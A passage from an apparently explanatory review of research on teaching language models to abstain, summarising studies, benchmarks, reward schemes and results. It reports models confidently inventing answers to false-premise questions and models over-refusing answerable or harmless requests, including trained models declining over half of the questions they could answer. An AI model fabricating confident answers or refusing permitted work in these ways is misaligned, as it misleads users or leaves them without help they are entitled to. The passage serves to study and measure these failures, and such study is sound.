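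Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, found a milder version of this in Qwen 2.5 7B. They attached a small network to the model and trained it to answer questions or say that it couldn't, using MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They then tested it on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the more likely continuation of a text. Each HellaSwag item came in four versions, one of which replaced the relevant text with unrelated text, so the right response was to abstain.

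In these transfer tests, the network's abstention score still ranked the questions well, with AUROCs of at least 0.918. Its decisions were much worse because it chose the most probable of its three outputs. Luo and colleagues therefore reset the cutoff so that the network abstained on the quarter of questions it scored as most likely to be unanswerable. They did the same for the original model, which had no extra training but had a "cannot answer" option in its prompt.

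| System, tested on HellaSwag | Accuracy with its own decision rule (%) | Accuracy with the cutoff reset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to abstain on MuSiQue | 68.2 | 74.4 |
| Original model with a "cannot answer" option | 70.2 | 78.4 |

Resetting the cutoff gained six to eight points without retraining, and the original model beat the trained one before and after the reset. With its own decision rule, the trained network had declined about 27% of the questions it could have answered. Training it on two datasets instead of one cut this share to about 10%, and its own rule then did as well as the reset cutoff.

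The reset needs no labelled examples, but it does require knowing what share of questions are unanswerable. Luo and colleagues knew the share was one in four because they had built the test that way. If only 2% of a help desk's questions are unanswerable, the same rule would wrongly decline at least 23% of all questions. A company would have to estimate the share from its own records and repeat the estimate when its customers or products change.

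The system that gives the paper its title uses a simpler score. Luo and colleagues average the model's internal state over passages that contain the answer to a question, average it again over passages that don't, and subtract:

d = average state (answer present) − average state (answer missing)

score = d · (state for the new question)

The assistant abstains when the score is low. The check adds almost no computation because the model computes this state anyway while preparing its reply. On RepLiQA, a set of questions about documents the models had not seen in training, the check raised the share of items that Qwen 2.5 7B handled correctly from 62.2% to 79.7%. On the other three sets, it made almost no difference or lowered the share by about a point.

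This score measures whether a passage contains the answer, not whether the thing in question exists. That is enough to keep an assistant within its documents, and it would correctly treat Quiet Rinse the same as a real feature missing from the manual. The main limitation is that reading internal states requires access to the model itself, which companies that rent a commercial model generally don't have.

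### Nothing in the answer gives it away

Anyone who can use a model can at least inspect its answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) examined whether doing so helps with Apple's small on-device language model, which other companies can also use in their apps. The model has roughly 3 billion parameters, and usually no second system checks its output.

The Apple model was tested on 110 questions with false premises, such as ones asking for a property of something that doesn't exist. It declined to answer or corrected the premise in 30.9% of cases. In the other 69.1%, it invented an answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. Three models of similar size confidently invented answers much less often, with rates of 26.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 12.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.3% for Ministral 3B. The Apple model's tendency to refuse varied by task.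 It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but refused to summarise 18.4% of a set of harmless texts.

The 69.1% may be somewhat too high because the grading program counted a reply as abstention only if it matched a list of phrases for refusing or challenging a premise. A reply that expressed doubt in an unusual way could therefore count as an invention. The comparison models also ran on a remote service instead of on a device, though they had the same questions and the same grading program.

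The model's stated confidence didn't help identify wrong answers, because it averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions whether or not the answers were right. Pandey and colleagues therefore looked for other signs that a user could see, using 3,019 confident answers, 858 of them right and 2,161 wrong. They trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right from 15 features, including length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, so given one right and one wrong answer, it would pick out the wrong one 55% of the time.

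That is slightly better than chance but far too weak to be useful. Gemma's errors were about as hard to spot, at 0.54, while Ministral's were a little easier, at 0.64. Only 108 of the wrong answers were inventions in response to false premises, so the result is mostly about ordinary factual errors. It also concerns the form of an answer. A dishwasher engineer would recognise an invented feature immediately, but customers who need to ask what a feature does have only the answer's form to go on.

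### Asking the same question five times

Pandey and colleagues had more success with consistency sampling. The app asks the model the same question five times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and answers only if the replies agree well enough. If the model is inventing an answer, the invention will often differ each time. The method needs no access to the model's internals.

On 76 of the false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%, which is from 57 to two. With so few questions, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. The method also made the model decline most ordinary questions, as the counts for 103 factual questions show:

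| | Correct answers | Confident wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five samples | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The share of given answers that were correct rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. Wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, but correct answers also fell, from 44 to 24. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, five samples score better when 24 − 5k is more than 44 − 59k, which means any k above about 0.37. The drop in errors would be worth the lost correct answers in most applications, although a user who gets no reply to 72% of ordinary questions might stop using the app.

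The other drawback is that every question needs five generations, which on a phone uses more battery and lengthens the wait. The app can run the samples together to save time, or use them only for questions where an error would be serious. It can't decide from a single reply, because none of the signals that take little compute had an AUROC above 0.56 when Pandey and colleagues tried them on factual questions, while agreement between samples reached 0.75.

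Abstaining when the samples disagree is important, because a majority vote never abstains and instead returns the most common invented answer. When Qin and colleagues took the most common of three replies as the answer, accuracy rose by only about one point.

### When the model invents the same thing every time

Consistency sampling fails if the model repeats its invention. If the model gives the same invented answer with probability q each time, and the app requires all five samples to match, the invention passes the check with probability q⁵, which is 3% for q = 0.5, 59% for q = 0.9 and 90% for q = 0.98.

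The value of q should depend on how much the question constrains the answer. A model that makes up a date for the Battle for Wagner has centuries to choose from, so its samples will probably disagree. "You can't lick a badger twice" allows far fewer answers, because the words suggest that nobody falls for the same trick again. "Levamisole dermatitis" is similar, since almost anyone who knows the two words would explain it as a skin reaction to the drug. The method may therefore work worse on questions about meaning, which on average led to more inventions in PhantomBench than questions about existence, dates or places.

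This is a guess, because Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the same invention appears in every sample. Some evidence comes from the study of missing contract definitions, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash often repeated the same wrong answer in every further attempt. But those questions were multiple-choice, and repetition is more likely there than in free text.

It is hard to decide whether two free-text definitions agree. Two correct explanations of a real proverb may share hardly any words, so a strict comparison would reject good answers. A loose comparison would accept five vague, invented definitions because they all describe an obscure skin complaint. Retrieval makes agreement even less informative, because five sampled answers based on the same fake paper on bixonimania will agree about its cause.

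Asking the model whether the thing exists can help with some of these cases. Five samples may well agree on a meaning for the badger phrase, possibly a sensible one, even if nobody uses it as a saying, so the app can ask the model in a fresh session whether anyone does. For "levamisole dermatitis", the familiar words could lead the model to give the same wrong answer to both questions, and then the only remaining protection is a list of recognised diagnoses.

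## How are models trained to abstain?

An answerability check doesn't change the model, so the check has to catch the same invented definitions every time. Developers can instead train the model on examples in which the right reply is to abstain. They first have to decide which questions the model should abstain on, and the main methods differ as much in how they choose these questions as in how they train the model.

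### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example questions paired with the replies the developer wants. The examples normally include the right answer to every question, whether or not the model knows it. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that this teaches models to guess. Their models are now very old, but later researchers still build on the recipe:

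1. Ask the model every question in a training set with known answers.
2. Separate the questions it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
3. Keep the answers to the questions it got right, and replace the others with an admission such as "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture.

Zhang and colleagues treated this version as a variant of their main method, which kept the right answer to every question and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A developer couldn't use the main method on an invented term, because there is no right answer to keep.

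The effect of relabelling is clearest on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. These are the results for LLaMA 7B on new questions of the same kinds as those in training, recalculated as shares of all questions.

| LLaMA 7B | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.8 | 62.2 | – |
| Fine-tuned on every right answer | 63.7 | 36.3 | – |
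| Fine-tuned with relabelled answers | 37.9 | 6.2 | 55.9 |

Relabelling removed most of the wrong answers, but also many right ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 63.7% of questions it hadn't trained on, so it could answer many of the questions it had originally got wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, relabelling scores higher than ordinary fine-tuning when k is above about 0.86.

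The recipe can also mislabel questions as known when the model only guessed the right answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, the original LLaMA 7B got 26.8% right, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it didn't know, about nine in ten of its correct answers were lucky guesses. After training, the model declined to answer about 90% of the questions.

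The wording of the admissions can also make them false. Zhang and colleagues drew on 16 expressions, including "We do not know", "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know". Most of these are claims about the world, not about the model. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the trained model replied that this was "not known", although the dataset gives Miami. It also replied that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, although he died in Paris. In both cases the model avoided a wrong answer but made a false statement about what other people know, whereas "I don't know" would have been true.

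### Ranking one reply above another

During fine-tuning, the model sees only replies it should imitate. Preference training gives it two replies to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For the Willenborg question, the preferred reply could be "I don't know" and the rejected one "New York", the model's answer after ordinary fine-tuning.

A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each reply, it measures how much training has changed the reply's probability:

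change = log(probability now ÷ probability before training)

It then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [change for preferred reply − change for rejected reply])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. If the preferred reply in every pair admits ignorance, the model can reduce the loss by admitting ignorance in reply to every question, so the training set also needs pairs in which the preferred reply is a correct answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal.

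Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built such a set for retrieval-augmented assistants in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. Their method, Trust-Align, starts with about 10,000 questions from three public datasets. For each question, they searched Wikipedia and a large web collection, and picked five documents that together supported the known answer about as well as the top 100 search results did. They then combined relevant and irrelevant documents in different ways to make about 70,000 pairs of a question and a set of documents.

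The researchers made a question unanswerable by pairing it with documents that resembled the ones containing the answer but didn't include it, much as a search for Quiet Rinse returns pages about rinse aid. For these questions, the preferred reply was an apology for not finding an answer in the search results. For answerable questions, GPT-4 wrote the preferred reply by combining the known facts with citations.

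The rejected replies were mistakes that a model had actually made. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets and collected about 41,000 of its faulty replies to the 70,000 pairs. About 13,000 answered a question that couldn't be answered from the documents, and almost 9,000 refused one that could. The rest had wrong claims or bad citations, and some replies had several faults. The researchers kept roughly the worst half, which left 19,000 pairs for DPO.

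On ASQA, one of the three datasets, the retrieved documents contained answers to 64% of the test questions. Llama 3 8B answered 1.5% of the questions when prompted with two examples, and 56.4% after Trust-Align. When the researchers removed every unanswerable question from the training set, leaving no examples of refusal, the model answered every test question, including the 36% that the documents didn't cover.

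The model often declined the wrong questions, even though the share it answered, 56.4%, was close to the ideal 64%. The paper's scores imply that it answered 119 of the 338 unanswerable questions and declined 194 of the 610 answerable ones, about a third of each.

Ranking answers with DPO added little to the models' ability to choose when to refuse. Song and colleagues found that DPO scored better on this than supervised fine-tuning alone in only 17 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. It improved citation quality more consistently.

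In Trust-Align, the preferred reply is a refusal when the documents don't contain the answer, even if the model could answer correctly without them. For example, if the documents cover only a firm's holiday policy, the model is trained to refuse a question about Australia's capital, even if it could have answered "Canberra". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also puts documents in the training prompt, but makes refusal the target only when the model and documents together don't provide the knowledge needed to answer. For the same model and question, the target would be "Canberra".

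### How much should "I don't know" earn?

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer therefore has to choose a score for abstaining. An earlier calculation fixed this score at 0 and varied the penalty for errors. Varying the abstention score instead shows more directly how training can go wrong.

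Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns a. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from answering, so it should answer when

2p − 1 > a, or p > (1 + a)/2

Take five questions on which the model's chances of being right are 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Reward for abstaining (a) | Confidence needed | Questions answered | Expected correct | Expected wrong |
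|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 3 | 2.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward for abstaining is −1, the model always guesses, because abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. If the reward is 1, the model always refuses, because abstaining earns as much as a correct answer and carries no risk. Both models have learned to get the highest reward available.

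The model also has to try abstaining before it can learn to. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several replies to each question, and training compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If a = 0 and five replies consist of one correct answer, one abstention and three wrong answers, the rewards are 1, 0, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.75, the abstention 0.5 and each wrong answer −0.75. Abstaining becomes more likely even though its reward is 0, because most of the other replies scored lower. But if all five replies are wrong answers, they all get the same reward, and the reward for abstaining has no effect.

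### Abstain-R1

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, to abstain and explain why. They focused on questions that are clear but can't be reliably answered because of missing information, a contradiction or a false premise.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples from 12 existing datasets. About half of the examples were unanswerable questions. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning and replies. Each reply to an unanswerable question had to start with an abstention, followed by a request for the missing information or an explanation of what was wrong.

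The reinforcement learning stage used SUM, a collection of 50,000 pairs of maths problems, with one answerable and one unanswerable version in each pair. Liang and colleagues don't describe how SUM's makers altered the problems, but one of their own examples shows the idea. In it, x is a positive number with cos(arctan(x)) = x, and the task is to find x² + y. The value of x² is (√5 − 1)/2, but the problem never defines y. A good response is to say "I don't know" and ask what y is. Asking about x would be the wrong clarification, because the problem already determines it.

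During training, about 70% of the problems were answerable. Each reply earned a point for following the required format, plus one of these rewards:

| Problem | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right reason | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without the right reason | 0.3 |
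| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A small judge model decided whether the reason matched a reference written in advance. In a sample of 174 explanations of maths problems, it rejected 94 of the 153 that a stronger judge accepted, so many good explanations earned only 0.3.

These rewards have an odd consequence. If a problem clearly has an answer, a wrong guess earns more than an honest "I don't know". The model learns to decline when it suspects that the *question* is faulty, and to guess when its own knowledge is. Suppose it would solve the problem half the time if the problem is answerable, and would give the right reason 80% of the time if it isn't. With probability u that the problem is unanswerable, declining has the higher expected reward when

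u × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) − (1 − u) > (1 − u) × 0.5

which means u above about 64%. Without the penalty for declining answerable problems, the threshold would drop to about 37%.

Liang and colleagues ran that comparison, among others. The percentages below are their results on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions from the same sources as the training data.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Declined with the right reason |
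|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| First stage only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| No unanswerable training data | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty for declining answerable problems | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Abstain-R1 (penalty of 1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
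| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

A model trained without unanswerable questions almost always guesses, and one trained without the penalty declines more than a third of the questions it should answer. The results don't perfectly match the calculation. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1 should have reduced refusals of both answerable and unanswerable questions, but refusals of unanswerable questions rose by four points, possibly because of chance variation between training runs.

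The row for reinforcement learning alone is consistent with GRPO, which reinforces the better answers among those the model already produces. The starting model declined 9.4% of the unanswerable questions, which gave training some refusals to reinforce. But it gave the right reason for only 0.6%, so training had almost no good explanations to reinforce without those the first stage supplied.

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model from early 2025. Liang and colleagues also say that it keeps its performance on answerable questions. This is true compared with the untrained model, but it got 10 points fewer right than the version trained without unanswerable questions. The gains were uneven. In maths, correct answers rose from 46.6% to 71.2%, and the model almost stopped wrongly declining questions. On questions of world knowledge, which are closer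 to asking what a term means, correct answers fell from 42.5% to 37.0%, and wrongly declined questions rose from 21.5% to 39.0%.

Prompting alone produced much of the improvement. With five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the original 3B model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and gave the right reason for 44.4%. It answered 50.4% of the answerable ones correctly, seven points fewer than Abstain-R1. Training still seems worthwhile for a company that will use a small model many times, since the reinforcement learning took only about 20 hours on one data-centre GPU.

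### Better labels for what a model knows

A model can guess correctly by luck, so whether it gets a single answer right is a poor guide to what it knows. Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) objected that this method gives each question only one label, although some of the ten answers may deserve more confidence than others.

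In their method, the model writes ten answers and marks each "sure" or "unsure", which counts as abstaining. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer earns a confidence reward if it is marked "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if it is marked "unsure" and its group has fewer. Suppose six answers are "Paris", three are "Lyon" and one is "Nice". The "Paris" answers earn the reward for "sure", and the other four earn it for "unsure". (With five for "Paris" and five for "Lyon", the rule rewards "sure" for both, although they can't both be right.)

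The model gets a separate reward for matching the known answer, because it could otherwise earn the confidence reward by repeating the same mistake ten times.

An and Xu trained two models on ParaRel and compared their method with R-Tuning. Their reliability score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model keeps answering the questions it used to get right and declines those it used to get wrong. On new ParaRel questions, Llama 3 8B scored 74.3 with their method and 79.0 with R-Tuning. But it answered 59.4% of all questions correctly with their method, compared with 40.5% with R-Tuning and 48.8% before training. The score has no category for questions that a model has learned to answer, so it probably undervalues their method here. Their method did better than R-Tuning on datasets not used in training.

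An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, kept the relabelling recipe and removed the doubtful examples. They asked the model 10,000 trivia questions and trained a probe on its internal states to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of internal states. A question's signed distance from the boundary is

d = (w · x + b) ÷ |w|

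where x is the internal state and the probe learns w and b. A large positive d suggests that the model knows the answer, and a large negative one that it doesn't. Near the boundary, in the "gray zone", the probe did little better than chance.

An and colleagues then applied the probe to the remaining training questions and kept only the quarter farthest from the boundary. They paired questions on the positive side with their correct answers and those on the negative side with "I don't know". On new trivia questions, Qwen 3 8B scored 77.6 for reliability after this training, compared with 75.0 after ordinary relabelling. Training on the quarter nearest the boundary gave 73.2, so the discarded examples seem to be worse. Keeping only 6.25% gave 68.1, probably because too few examples remained.

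A simpler filter, which kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, did nearly as well. It scored 76.2, compared with 75.6 for one of the two versions of the probe method, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal states.

Even with clean labels, developers still have to choose how cautious the model should be. When the training set was fixed at 20,000 examples, increasing the share with real answers raised the number of both correct and wrong answers. In supervised training, that share affects the model's caution much as the reward for abstaining does in reinforcement learning.

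### What the labels teach

Models can be trained to answer "I don't know" both to questions whose answers they haven't learned, such as where Blaine Willenborg was born (which LLaMA 7B couldn't answer), and to questions with no established answer, such as what "levamisole dermatitis" means. Most training recipes include only the first kind.

| Recipe | What the model learns to decline | Invented things in training? |
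|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | Real questions it got wrong | No |
| Trust-Align | Real questions that the documents don't answer | No |
| Semantic confidence reward | Answers that few of its other attempts agree with | No |
| Purging the Gray Zone | Real questions that a probe classes as clearly unknown | No |
| Abstain-R1, first stage | Questions with no reliable answer | Yes, a small share |
| Abstain-R1, reinforcement learning | Maths problems with a flaw | No |

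Abstain-R1's first stage uses 12 datasets, including Alcuna, which has questions about made-up entities, and two sets of questions with false or doubtful assumptions. Alcuna provides at most a few per cent of the examples. Liang and colleagues also took answerable questions from it, so at least some of its questions must come with facts about the made-up entity. A model could learn from such questions to notice a missing fact without learning to doubt that the entity exists.

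The maths problems have a similar limitation. A careful reader can see from the problem alone that y is undefined, but nothing in "How do I turn on Quiet Rinse?" shows that the feature doesn't exist. The model needs a manual or its own knowledge to find that out.

Trust-Align comes closest to teaching models what a help desk needs, because its preferred refusal says only that the search results contain no answer. It would not help with bixonimania, because its rule counts a question as answerable if a document supports an answer, even a false one.

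The semantic confidence reward could even reinforce invented definitions if a developer added invented terms to its training questions. Like consistency sampling, it relies on agreement, so ten matching explanations of "levamisole dermatitis" would each earn the reward. The developer would have to override the rule by labelling the term as invented. That label would stay correct for later models unless somebody started using the term, because any model's definition of a word like "Airsicol" is an invention. R-Tuning's labels, however, have to be made again for every model, because a question that one model gets wrong may be easy for its successor.

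## Does trained abstention carry over to new questions, domains and retrieval?

A developer can label "Airsicol" as invented, but customers will ask about names that no training set contains. Abstention training is therefore useful only if it transfers, which means that the model applies what it learned on one kind of question to another. When a customer asks about Quiet Rinse, the question can differ from the training data in three ways:

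- The dataset is new. A model that learned to decline trivia questions now gets questions about appliances.
- The reason for declining is new. The model learned to say "I don't know" about Blaine Willenborg's birthplace, which is on record, and now has to notice that a name may refer to nothing.
- The evidence is new. The model learned to judge its own memory, and now has to judge that memory together with retrieved passages.

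A change of dataset alone can make trained abstention less reliable. For example, a network trained on MuSiQue declined too many HellaSwag questions. Testing whether abstention carries over to new reasons for declining is harder, because researchers need questions that are unanswerable for different reasons.

### Six reasons to abstain

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets that contain both answerable and unanswerable questions. They sorted the unanswerable ones by the reason a model should abstain, illustrated here with one example each:

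| Reason | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How long will it be before AI takes over the world? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon world record? |
| The answer depends on opinion | Which of these paintings is more beautiful? |
| A necessary fact is missing | What dose does my dog need at 5 mg per kg? |
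| The user's meaning is unclear | What is the capital of Georgia? |

The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The judge counted a reply as abstention if the tested model admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question.

Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, and nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing information. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages, but no model led on every dataset. OpenAI's o1, for example, beat GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions but not overall. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than the smallest. Kirichenko and colleagues list false premises, missing details and matters of opinion among the persistent difficulties.

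Given this variation, a developer can't test a model on unsolved scientific questions and assume that it will also reject false premises. The variation doesn't prove that each reason for abstaining calls for a separate skill, because the datasets also differ in length and difficulty. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

### Training that rewards only right answers

The same benchmark also shows that training on one subject can change abstention on others. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, that its developers released after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then DPO mostly raised recall, although fine-tuning sharply lowered it on questions with missing facts. Recall fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a maths answer is right or an instruction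 was followed.

They suggest that training a model with a clear-cut reward for correct answers makes it worse at handling questions that have no correct answer. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a model should always guess if errors and abstentions both earn nothing.

They then compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models that their developers had started from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on maths and science questions, which reasoning training usually covers. The researchers had made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a solvable problem, and the reasoning models often made up the missing facts.

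Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. Its reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but it still gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model abstain without causing many more unnecessary refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness.

An obvious remedy is to reward abstention as well, which Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried with time-dependent questions in *When Silence Is Golden*. In one example, GPT-4o was asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967 and named Pierre Fabre. She had divorced in 1965, so the right reply is that there is no answer. The question resembles one about an invented term because "Anna Karina's spouse in 1966" refers to nobody, even though every word is familiar.

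They first fine-tuned small models on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o1, then used GRPO with these rewards:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | An answer | 0 to 2, depending on its match with the right one |
| Has an answer | "No Answer" | 0 |
| Has no answer | "No Answer" | 1 |
| Has no answer | An answer | 0 |

Suppose that a question has no answer with probability u, and that the model would answer it correctly with probability p if it has one. If a fully correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one earns 0, "No Answer" has the higher expected reward when

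u > 2p(1 − u), so u > 2p/(1 + 2p)

For p = 0.8, the model should abstain only when it estimates a probability above about 62% that the question has no answer. Like Abstain-R1's rewards, these rewards train a model to detect questions without answers, but not to abstain when it can't answer a question that has one.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model identified by 20% over fine-tuning alone. A model with 1.5 billion parameters also beat GPT-4o on exact answers. But Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models overconfident, and that reinforcement learning improved accuracy but carried a similar risk. This may be partly because the rewards never penalise a confident wrong answer more than an unnecessary abstention. A model trained this way could learn to recognise a gap between two marriages while still explaining "levamisole dermatitis".

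### Things that are newer than the documents

Neither study tested models that could use both their own memory and a search engine. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, built from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*. It also provides the best evidence on newer models, covering 27 that range from Llama 3.3 to Gemma 4.

The assistant had access to 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The unanswerable questions come from 170 pages that contributors created later. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The game's makers added this item after the cut-off, so the assistant finds pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour but nothing on copper. Copper horse armour provides 4 points, but the assistant should say that it lacks the information.

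A language model wrote the questions in several steps:

1. It read three random passages from the old pages and wrote a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse towards a fence.
2. A search found passages related to the scenario, in the old pages for an answerable question and in the new ones for an unanswerable question.
3. The model picked a fact from one of these passages and wrote a question about it, which went after the scenario.
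4. A different model checked that the old pages contained the answer to each answerable question and not to any unanswerable one.

This produced 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. The scenarios make the task harder because they lead the search towards familiar subjects. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested abstained more often.

Unlike Trust-Align's training, DeclineCraft also accepts answers from a model's memory, so an abstention is correct only if neither the documents nor the model's memory has the answer. The researchers therefore checked whether the models had learned about the new items in training by asking every unanswerable question without documents. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, but its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so it must have guessed from older rules of the game. No model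 with an unknown cut-off date scored higher, so there was no sign of a leak.

The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions to which the model replies that it doesn't know the answer. A reply that denies the item exists does not count as a correct abstention. For example, Qwen 3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, then gave the value for gold horse armour. The table shows average percentages over 40 configurations, which include some models run both with and without reasoning.

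| | No documents | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

A single search made models more likely to answer when they could and to abstain when they couldn't. Xie and colleagues had found that search slightly lowered abstention on false premises. The results probably differ because models can reject egg-laying tigers from memory, but nothing in their memory contradicts copper horse armour. Retrieved passages that list every other kind of horse armour at least show that copper is missing.

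In both studies, further searching did harm. Letting the model search again lowered correct abstention by 10 points and raised accuracy by less than one point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. It invented three types when it had no documents, and correctly abstained after one search. After further searches, it found a page on the Magma Cube, claimed that "Magma Cube" was another name for the Sulfur Cube, and listed the Magma Cube's sizes.

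Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered average abstention, as did adding two common refinements to the search. Plain keyword search gave the highest average abstention of the six search methods tested, but few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant.

### What newer models have shown

With one search, how often a model abstained correctly was not significantly associated with its release date or size, although larger models answered more accurately. Gemma 4 31B abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and Qwen3-Next on 13.0%. The 27 models tested include no Claude model and only smaller versions of GPT-5 and Gemini, so the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

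DeclineCraft also tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than AbstentionBench did, because 13 of its models can run with reasoning on or off and are otherwise identical. Without documents, reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points. With one search, the average effect was close to zero, because gains in the Qwen 3 models offset losses in the others.

Much of the loss without documents came from models switching from abstaining to denying that the item existed. With reasoning, 372 abstentions became denials, and only 51 denials became abstentions. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials as abstentions too, the effect of retrieval remained, but the findings on reasoning and release date changed. Many of these denials would probably count as abstentions under AbstentionBench, whose definition includes pointing out what is wrong with a question, so the two benchmarks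 agree less than their headline results suggest.

Denying that an invented item exists would be correct, but the old pages support only "I find no record", whether or not the item is invented, and DeclineCraft rewards that reply. A company that cares only about invented features could add the two kinds of declining together, which gives about 70% with one search. This total may be slightly too high, because some of the denials also contain a guess.

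### Models trained to abstain

Thakur and colleagues then tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain: two versions of Trust-Align, trained with retrieved documents, and Abstain-R1, trained without them. The table shows the results with one search, in per cent. Attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy, all answerable questions |
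|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.7 | about 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.0 | about 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7 | 75.9 | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B, same prompt | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.9 |

Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly far more often than the model it came from, but it declined more than half of the questions it should have answered. Thakur and colleagues point out that it was trained on a different rule, to abstain whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer. That explains little of these refusals, because the search returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Under that rule, the model should have declined no more than about 9% of them.

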